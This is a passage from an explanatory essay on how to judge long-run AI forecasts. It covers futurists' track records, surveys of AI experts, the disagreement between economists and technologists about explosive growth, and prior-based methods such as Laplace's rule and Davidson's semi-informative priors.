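All of these scores are far below 0.25, mainly because the events were rare, so "probably not" was usually right. It is more informative to compare the scores with the error from always forecasting the average frequency. Experts on nuclear weapons cut that error by more than half, whereas expertise on borders didn't help at all. Errors also grew the further ahead the forecast was, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

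There is little evidence for the nuclear experts' skill. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the last two count twice because both groups forecast them. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were experts on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. A weapons programme takes years and leaves signs. Forecasters could also look at countries that had already acquired nuclear weapons, but there are no earlier cases of superintelligence to count.

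Long forecasts also go wrong because people tend to underestimate how fast a risk adds up. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance in the next five years, and the same chance in every five-year period after that, should give it a 47% chance over thirty years.

Tetlock's later tournaments identified superforecasters, people selected for their strong record of accuracy, mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months. That record is good evidence that they reason carefully about probabilities, but nobody has yet tested whether their accuracy extends to forecasts about 2050.

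### Is a 45% hit rate good?

Few futurists gave probabilities, so people who check their record usually count how many predictions came true. Karnofsky commissioned one such count from a small firm, Arb Research, and reports it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right, and chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and marked each one right, wrong, or ambiguous. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

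| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, unclear cases left out | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each one the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. It also rated how surprising each prediction would have seemed at the time. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right, including his 1964 forecast that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. Heinlein got one of his 17 right. Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people making a modest effort.

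The software engineer Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions strictly as written. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Several other futurists were too vague to score.

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on how his predictions are scored. One widely repeated article credits him with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu scored predictions from the same list and got 7%. Volunteers who rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. When Luu averaged the volunteers' ratings of each prediction, only three out of 105 rounded to "true".

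Luu says he and Karnofsky disagree for two main reasons. Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the calculation, while Luu counts them as misses. Arb also gave credit for statements that Luu thinks nobody could get wrong, such as one that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity. Karnofsky was arguing that the world should take forecasts about AI seriously, and Luu accuses him of repeatedly rounding up in favour of that conclusion.

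The accusation has some force, but stricter rules can't explain the whole gap. Luu accepts that the three novelists still do much better than his futurists even when near misses count as wrong. His rule also doesn't suit every purpose, because it treats a technology that arrives in 2023 instead of 2019 the same as one that never arrives. Someone betting on a date needs that strictness, but someone deciding which technologies to prepare for could learn something from a forecast that was four years early.

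Karnofsky also distinguishes being wrong from being overconfident. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a famous work of professional futurism from 1967, got about 45% of its forecasts right. Muehlhauser reads its language as implying at least 90% confidence. If each forecast is assigned 90% confidence, the book's Brier score is about 0.45, much worse than it would have been with 50% confidence in each. The same forecasts would have been quite useful if each had begun with "perhaps".

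Luu thinks the worst forecasters relied on one big idea, most often exponential growth, and knew little about the fields they applied it to. Around 2000, Kurzweil expected computing speed to grow faster than exponentially, although undergraduate courses were already teaching why the usual way of making processors faster would soon stop working. The better forecasters Luu found, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their own industry in detail and examined their mistakes. But he picked those examples from memory, and people are more likely to remember forecasters who turned out to be right.

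### Simon's twenty years

The early predictions about AI came from people who knew the field. In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, announced that machines could already think, learn and create. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes their predictions for the next ten years or so. One was that a computer would become world chess champion, which took forty years.

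In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that he may have been wrong only about the timing. That defence works for the claim that such machines will eventually exist, but Simon gave a date, and in 1985 computers couldn't do most people's jobs.

Part of the explanation is that early AI researchers didn't know how much work remained. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites a history of the field in which they expected to work out how people think within years, and then to build machines that thought the same way.

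*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away. Expert predictions contradicted each other and looked just like predictions that had already failed. Knowing how to build AI systems apparently didn't help people predict when much better ones would arrive. Forecasting AI in about twenty years is also convenient for the forecaster, because the date is soon enough to attract attention but so far off that few readers will remember to check it.

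The people who publish dates may not be typical of their field, though. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI even by 2014, and they were right. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* says the usual complaint, that people always put AI twenty years away, is weak. It gives a median date of 2042 for predictions made since 2000, which shows that not all forecasters were repeating "in twenty years", though it doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate.

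Sceptics made bad predictions in the same period. Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. That was true at the time, but a program beat him two years later.

### When AI beat the forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned of AI performance on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 7% to about 13% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50%. On a broad set of exam questions, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. On a test of whether image-recognition programs could withstand deliberate tampering, AI improved less than they predicted.

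One year's results can depend heavily on luck. On 30 June, the last day that counted, Google announced the model that reached 50%. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the mathematics forecast would have looked far more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, found a similar pattern over three years. In 2022 it asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Across four AI tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to the results that occurred, and experts gave about 25%.

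The people with the best general forecasting records therefore did worse than the specialists. One likely reason is that superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Most things change slowly, so this method suits politics but not a field that has just sped up. In 2026 the institute said that its expert panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

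Sceptics' forecasts are harder to score when they don't include numbers. Alexander points out that in 2019, 2022 and 2023, Steven Pinker doubted that AI would progress much further. In 2023, Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Gary Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted in 2022 that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 no longer made them.

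These criticisms are fair, but Alexander chose the examples during an argument with Pinker. Neither sceptic gave a date or a probability, so their statements are vague in the same way as the futurists' promises. Shortly before GPT-4 appeared, Marcus also correctly predicted that it would still invent facts. He has been better at identifying weaknesses than at predicting how long they would last.

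### From 2060 to 2047, and to 2032

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about human-level machines several times, and the answers changed little until 2023. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included some of the people surveyed in 2016.

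| Survey | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | about 170 | Most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | about 740 | Same as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | about 2,800 | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |

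The forecast date moved 13 years closer in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI researchers probably had not expected such systems to become so capable so soon, or they would have had less reason to change their forecasts.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in different ways shifts the date by 10 to 15 years. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later. They attribute the gap to the time that economic deployment takes. But respondents were told to consider whether machines could do each occupation, not whether companies had adopted them, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents gave first impressions rather than worked-out forecasts.

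Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, moved further. Sarma and colleagues say its forecasts for AGI went from about fifty years away to about five by 2025. In late July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. The general system must pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car from instructions. October 2032 was more than six years away, so the forecast had at least stopped getting closer.

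The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious than Metaculus. In spring 2026, its median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047 on the same condition. Part of the gap with Metaculus comes from the institute's high bar for AGI, which must do better work than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

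Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after machines could do most jobs, which meant by about the 2070s. Some people who study AI risk now give it a serious chance within a year or two. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecast has yet come true, so nobody can check how well calibrated these forecasters are on the event itself. The only forecasts that can be judged so far are those whose dates have passed, and all of them were wrong.

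### AI 2027 so far

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The authors called 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers missed this distinction.

Kokotajlo's group graded its own scenario, which most futurists don't do. Early in 2026 it judged that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known test of software repair by the middle of 2025, but the best models that summer scored about 75%. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer that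 the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive about a year late.

Later events fit the scenario better. In it, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress two and then three times as fast around January 2027. Cotra's reading of METR's assessment implies a two- to threefold speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026, which would put the company on schedule or slightly ahead. That figure is an inference from a contested estimate, and the scenario's boldest claims are about 2027.

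### What do short-range surprises say about the next thirty years?

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress several times in a row should suspect that they are too cautious. Moving all their predicted dates earlier would correct this only if their short-range and long-range errors have the same cause.

How long superintelligence would take to arrive depends on how much progress it requires and how fast AI improves. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 expected it to take thirty years, and AI then improved twice as fast as he had assumed. He should cut his estimate to fifteen years if he was right about how much progress was needed, but keep it at thirty if twice as much is needed.

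Benchmark results show how fast AI is improving, but they are poor evidence of how far it still has to go. Simon's mistake was largely to underestimate how much remained. Machines did learn to prove theorems and play chess, but those skills turned out to be a much smaller part of human work than he supposed. An Olympiad medal could mislead in the same way, because the problems are already defined and have answers that people can check.

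Forecasters also learn from their surprises. The experts who predicted 2060 in 2022 have since moved their dates earlier, so anyone who now subtracts another decade because of the old errors may be correcting the same mistake twice. *AI 2027*, which predicted rapid progress from the start, overestimated most of what could be measured in its first year. When the institute scored its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run.

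Most of the forecasts that AI progress has exceeded covered one to three years, during which developers could keep raising their spending. Forecasting AI in the 2050s also requires predicting how much companies will invest, what governments will allow and which methods will replace the present ones. Benchmarks don't test anyone's ability to predict these things. In 1975, von Foerster's population formula was proving more accurate than the forecasts of cautious demographers, but it predicted more than 8 billion people for 2005, when there were about 6.5 billion.

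## Why do economists and AI researchers still disagree?

Economists and AI researchers have argued about explosive growth for years without coming much closer to agreement. Most of the available evidence fits both views, so people's conclusions depend heavily on their prior beliefs, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. But the two professions disagree less about the next few years than their most quoted members suggest, and part of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions.

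### Forecasts from 0.07 to 30 percentage points

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points, and the highest, from a model by Epoch AI, is 30 points. If the economy would otherwise grow 2% a year, Acemoglu's figure would make it 0.7% larger after a decade than it would be without AI, and Epoch's would make it 13 times as large.

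In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy describes a chart in which Cunningham separates "AI Insiders" from "Economists and Institutionalists". Twelve of the 14 forecasts are for AI to add less than three points. Almost all the economists expect less than that, while the insiders expect much more.

But the forecasters were often answering different questions. Korinek and Suh are economists, but Cunningham lists them at 18 points because they assumed that AI would be able to do all human work within 20 years. Under some reasonable assumptions, Epoch's model produced growth of 30% a year in the United States over the next ten years, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he personally expected such growth to take longer.

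The low forecasts are also less independent than they appear. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's for the United States both use Acemoglu's assumption that companies will find it profitable to automate only 23% of the tasks AI could affect. If that figure is too low, all three forecasts are too low.

Colleagues can disagree too. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who later founded Mechanize together, compared their timelines for milestones such as sustained growth above 5% a year. Some differed by a factor of two or three.

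Most of the gap disappears when both professions forecast the same thing over a short period. *AI's phony war?*, from Faster, Please!, reaches the same conclusion, "except where it matters most". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study, compared forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median member of every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but the US economy to grow only 2.5% a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could raise growth a great deal.

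### A debate that changed few minds

The institute had already tried to settle the longer-range disagreement in a 2022 tournament. Its own account, written with Rose Hadshar, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various catastrophic risks took part. (Asterisk reverses these numbers and calls all the experts AI experts.) One question was whether world output would, in any year up to 2100, exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15%.

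Participants read each other's explanations, and the institute rewarded them for correctly predicting what the other group would say. But Asterisk reports that after months of this, the median superforecaster's estimate had fallen from 5% to 2.5%, further from the AI experts' estimate, which stayed at 25%.

The 25% is much less reliable than it looks, because it is the median of only five people's answers. Experts of all kinds gave 19%. When the institute repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, 23 AI specialists gave a median of 5%, compared with 3% for superforecasters.

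In that survey, the institute also asked the 23 specialists about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same jump in world output, and they gave it a 15% chance. That is higher than their figure for 2100, which is impossible for the same event, so some of them must have been reacting to the name. Nobody was paid for accuracy, which may have made people careless. Superforecasters were consistently doubtful, but the AI specialists' estimates ranged from 5% to 25%, depending on whom the institute asked and how.

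The participants may not have had enough time to consider each other's arguments, so the institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, with 22 people who held very different beliefs about AI. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments well enough for the other side to accept the summary. Their forecasts still did not converge.

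Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement, at least among these 22 people. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Also, their main subject was the risk of an AI catastrophe rather than economic growth.

### Weak evidence and starting beliefs

Clancy, who doubts that growth will explode, suggests that the disagreement persists because the arguments on both sides are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so people on either side have little reason to change their minds. They fall back on starting beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

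Bayes' rule shows how much the starting beliefs matter. It multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the evidence if growth will explode divided by its probability if growth won't. Evidence with a ratio of three raises a probability of 2.5% (odds of 1 to 39) to about 7% (3 to 39), and a probability of 25% (1 to 3) to 50% (3 to 3).

| Likelihood ratio | Someone who starts at 2.5% | Someone who starts at 25% |
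|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 77% |
| 100 | 72% | 97% |

Two people can accept the same evidence, reason perfectly and still end up further apart. If the evidence is three times as likely when explosive growth is coming as when it isn't, the gap between their estimates grows from 22.5 to 43 percentage points. Evidence with a ratio of 100 would leave both of them thinking explosive growth is likely, but economic models and analogies with past technologies are far weaker evidence than that.

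Different starting beliefs explain only part of the disagreement, because the two groups apparently also weighed the arguments differently. The superforecasters moved from 5% to 2.5%, which is what Bayes' rule gives for evidence that is about twice as likely if growth will not explode as if it will. If the AI experts had read the same debate in the same way, they should have dropped from 25% to 14%, but they stayed at 25%.

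People often disagree about how much AI test scores count as evidence. Someone who thinks the tests resemble real jobs will treat a sudden rise in scores as strong evidence of coming automation, while someone who has watched companies take years to adopt ordinary software may give it almost no weight. Both are relying on beliefs about things other than AI, such as what jobs involve and how quickly companies change, to decide how much the scores count.

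### How much history is relevant?

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that they think science cannot settle:

- Is intelligence possible without biology, and could we recognise it?
- How long a period should people use to predict technology?
- Will progress accelerate, continue at a steady rate or stagnate?

Growth forecasters can accept that artificial intelligence is possible and still expect slow adoption, so the question of whether it is possible divides them less than it divides philosophers. How to recognise intelligence is more contentious. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu argues that intelligence is general-purpose and usually well adapted to its surroundings, but he suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence". Someone who agrees with him will see a high test score as much weaker evidence that AI can replace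 a manager than someone who disagrees will.

The choice of period has a larger effect on the numbers. Suppose someone counts two great accelerations in economic growth, from farming and industry, over the past 12,000 years. If such events happen at random at that rate, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1%. Someone who counts only from 1700 finds one acceleration in 326 years and gets a chance of about 20%. Starting just before the Industrial Revolution favours a higher estimate, but any starting date needs a defence. These two crude calculations use much the same history, and their results are close to the estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts, respectively.

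Forecasters also have to decide which past events resemble AI. In a debate with Tamay Besiroglu, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy agreed that past accelerations gave some reason to expect another, but pointed out that several transformative technologies had arrived since the first Industrial Revolution without explosive growth. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), Diane Coyle similarly compares broadband internet, which added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, with the most extreme of Anthropic's published scenarios, in which the economy grows 15.4% a year. She also objects that most economic studies of AI estimate how much more people could produce but leave out what they would want the extra output for.

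Besiroglu compares AI to workers rather than broadband. In Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he returns to the cost of chips that could match a brain, and argues that the economy's productive capacity could double every year if software were as efficient as the brain. To people who find this comparison natural, the history of broadband is almost irrelevant.

Fisher and Severini describe progress as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Growth accelerates if innovations come faster than bottlenecks, and stagnates if bottlenecks come faster. Sceptics also have to make assumptions about this race. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. Modis admitted at the time that his estimate was only notional, but he needed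 a ceiling for his S-curve and could not determine one from the early data.

### Money, careers and who joins which profession

In *Los que más necesitan entender la IA no la entienden*, the entrepreneur Charles Ferguson thinks most people in the AI industry are wildly optimistic, partly because they stand to make money and partly because they sincerely believe in the technology. He was similarly optimistic thirty years ago, when he founded a company that made software for building websites and believed it would free people from gatekeepers and enlighten everyone. He accuses economists of a different kind of tunnel vision because they assume that markets always adjust smoothly and that extreme outcomes aren't worth considering.

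People also choose their profession partly because of what they already believe. Suppose one computer scientist in ten expects AI to transform the economy, and they are nine times as likely as the others to join an AI company. Half of those who join will then expect a transformation, even if nobody has learned anything new. Polls of AI experts can be skewed in the same way. Müller and Bostrom got replies from fewer than a third of the people they invited, and people who think the subject is silly are probably less likely to answer.

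Academic careers can have the opposite effect, because a young economist who writes about an economy where machines do nearly everything may worry about looking unserious. Economists have good reasons to prefer models they can fit to past data, but there are no past data on such an economy. According to Fisher and Severini, universities have long been reluctant to discuss very long-run technological change, which left the subject to people outside mainstream research.

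Both professions' views have changed over time. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of his colleagues, in universities and in industry, were deeply sceptical of optimism like Kurzweil's. Many have presumably changed their minds because AI improved so much, but the field has also grown enormously and attracted people excited by that improvement. Surveys that don't follow the same people over time can't separate the two effects.

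Money is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. If it were, AI company employees should forecast much faster growth than everyone else, but their median forecast for the next few years is the same 2.5%. Financial motives are a reason to discount a chief executive's unsupported prediction, but a published model has the same strengths and flaws regardless of who paid for it.

### What a responsible sceptic can claim

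In his November 2026 essay, Williams describes and broadly endorses a "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human brains do. She doesn't dismiss today's systems as fancy auto-complete or confidently predict that progress is about to stop. But she doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, because this would be the largest and fastest change in human history, and changes like that almost never happen.

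Williams thinks that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that her opponents might be right. Someone who gives explosive growth by 2100 a 7% chance expects it not to happen, but she would still want her government to have a plan. People who disagree a great deal about the forecast can therefore largely agree about what to do.

Someone who starts out sceptical should still change her mind when the evidence warrants it. Williams mentions a mathematician at Anthropic who announced in November that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified the proof independently. This is overwhelming evidence that AI can contribute to original mathematics. It is much weaker evidence of explosive growth, because we might also see such a proof in a world where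 AI is brilliant at mathematics but a shortage of nurses and builders holds growth to 4%. A sceptic can fairly continue to doubt explosive growth, as long as she admits how far AI has come in mathematics.

### What new data could settle

Growth figures will test the boldest predictions within a few years. If the American economy is growing 2 or 3% a year in 2030, Anthropic's extreme scenario will have been wrong, and if it is growing 10%, Acemoglu's estimate will look far too low. Besiroglu has suggested two other kinds of evidence. A long run of growth below 2% despite major AI milestones would count against his own side. AI that could cheaply do complex office work in realistic simulations would count against the economists, though the same result inside real companies would be stronger evidence.

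Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind the forecasts even sooner by measuring how many tasks companies automate, how much they save, and whether output rises or the remaining human work holds it back. AI Frontiers also traces the range of forecasts to specific assumptions whose predictions people can already test. The results of such tests could quite quickly narrow the gap between the forecasts of 0.07 and 3 points.

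The disagreement about the rest of the century will last much longer. Suppose someone gives explosive growth a 25% chance by 2100, including a 5% chance that it happens by 2035. If it hasn't happened by then, she should lower her estimate only to about 21% (0.20 / 0.95). A decade of ordinary growth would show that predictions of a boom by 2030 were wrong, but it would be little evidence against a boom in the 2060s.

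Even the final result might not show who judged the chances better. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* makes this point about forecasts of human extinction, where one group put the risk at 3% and another at 0.4%, and survival would be consistent with both. Superforecasters put the chance of a growth boom by 2100 at 2.5%, while AI experts put it at 25%. If no boom comes, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.3 times the probability the experts did. A boom would be far more informative, because the experts gave it ten times the probability the superforecasters did.

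Past accuracy doesn't yet show which side is more likely to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions with answers by mid-2025. Those questions covered at most three years, in an economy where people still did nearly all the work. Until machines can do most of that work, economists can't measure how fast output would then grow.

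## How should one judge a long-run claim about AI?

Readers can't yet compare a forecast for 2040 with the outcome, so they can judge it by how the forecaster arrived at it. A forecast deserves more trust if something could prove it wrong, if there is a reason for the trend to continue, and if the method has worked before. By these standards, Ajeya Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year and Moll and Imas's view that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely for 10 to 15 years each have one weak step. Data from the next few years could show whether those steps are correct.

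### Five checks

1. Fix the quantity, the threshold, the date and the probability. If any of these is missing, the forecaster can reinterpret the claim after seeing the result.
2. Find the mechanism that is supposed to keep the trend going. Very different curves can fit the same past data, and only the mechanism gives a reason to choose between them.
3. Test the method on earlier data. If it can't predict what has already happened, there is little reason to trust it about the future.
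4. Vary the assumptions. If a small change in one number moves the date by decades, the forecast is mostly a guess about that number.
5. Name observations that would count against the claim, and when they should appear. Otherwise its supporters can explain away any result.

Sceptics have to pass the same checks. Someone who says that AI will not transform the economy also needs a threshold, a date, and a mechanism that holds the economy back.

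Defining exactly what a claim predicts can be difficult. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often confuse: a developer has an AI with some ability, companies use it widely, and it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

A forecasting question needs exact wording even when the event seems clear-cut. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. If a mathematician solved one of these problems with AI's help, forecasters could still disagree about whether AI had solved it, unless the question specified how much human help it allowed.

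A stated mechanism also makes a forecast easier to dispute. *METR Time Horizons* bases its prediction of slower growth on reinforcement learning's rising share of spending on compute, so a reader who disagrees can challenge that reasoning. The prediction could also be proved wrong by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests forecasting methods by fitting several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and comparing how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Predicting left-out data is a much better test of a curve than how closely it matches the data used to fit it. But a few years of data can test only short forecasts, so success here is weak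 support for a forecast twenty years ahead.

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power show why assumptions are worth varying. In 2020 Cotra used this approach and got a median arrival date for AGI of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now give a date of about 2030 with newer data. They add that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. A tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by less than two years if developers' computing power grows fourfold a year, but by almost nine years if it grows 30% a year.

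Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take decades should revise their assumptions if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. People who expect AGI soon should doubt their forecast if training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce models that still fail on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### Laplace's rule and seventy years without AGI

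Before studying the details of a claim, a forecaster can ask how often similar things have happened. For AGI the count is zero, but that doesn't make the chance zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and starts by considering every possible chance equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

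1 / (n + 2),

and the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k / (n + k + 1).

AI research became a field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College. After seventy years without AGI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance (about 1.4%) that it arrives in the next year and a 10/81 chance (about 12%) that it arrives in the next ten.

The rule does poorly when applied to the start of the period. In 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years, which is more optimistic than even Simon and Newell were. The result also depends on when the counting starts. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, counts only 14 failures and gets a 40% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

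Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the idea of trials but replaces the assumption that the first has a 50% chance of success. He asks what chance it would have been reasonable to give the first year, based on other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and on technologies that transformed work and society. He favours a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the chance in the first year was 1/X, the simplest version of his method gives a chance of 1/(X + n) for the next year after n years of failure. Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2.

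| Chance given to the first year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure make little difference in the lower rows. A starting chance of 1 in 300 per year falls only to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

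He also questions whether a trial should be a year. If researchers make progress by working and by running experiments, it makes more sense to count each fixed percentage increase in their total work, or in the computing power they use, as a trial. Both have grown fast, so the coming decade contains many more trials than it would if each year were one trial. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research work and 15% when he counted computing power. Combining these and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. His central figure for 2100 was 20%.

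Davidson deliberately left nearly everything people know about current AI out of these numbers. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on how many researchers and how much computing power the field had, and whether anyone had built AGI. That person would make the same forecast whether the best AI of 2026 could barely play draughts or could prove new theorems.

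A forecaster should therefore treat these figures as a starting point and update them with Bayes' rule. If what we know about today's systems is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, a probability of 8% rises to about 47%. Nobody can measure that factor of ten, and forecasters can easily count some evidence twice. For example, the figure based on computing power already accounts for its rapid growth, so someone who starts from that figure should count only what AI can do with that power as new evidence.

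### When a claim needs five things to be true

Many long-run claims depend on several conditions. If a claim requires five independent conditions, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But if each condition is 95% likely once the earlier ones hold, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

The chance that all the conditions hold is the product of each one's chance given that the earlier ones hold. Conditions often share causes, so these chances can be much higher than those the same person would give for each condition alone. For example, companies may be unlikely to reorganise their offices around AI as things stand, but quite likely to do so once AI can do most office work for a tenth of the cost.

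The first condition, however, has no earlier condition that could raise its chance. If it stays at 80% and the other four rise to 95%, the chance that all five hold is 65%. If we know only that each of the five has an 80% chance, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the conditions always hold or fail together, and 0 if exactly one condition fails in every possible case.

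A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and treating them as independent. The estimate falls further if the sceptic gives nearly certain steps only 80%, which looks modest, and leaves out other routes to the same result. Davidson tested a model in which researchers had to achieve several separate goals to reach AGI. This lowered his estimate of the chance of AGI in the field's first decades but made little difference to his estimate for 2036, because he didn't assume that most of the goals were still unmet.

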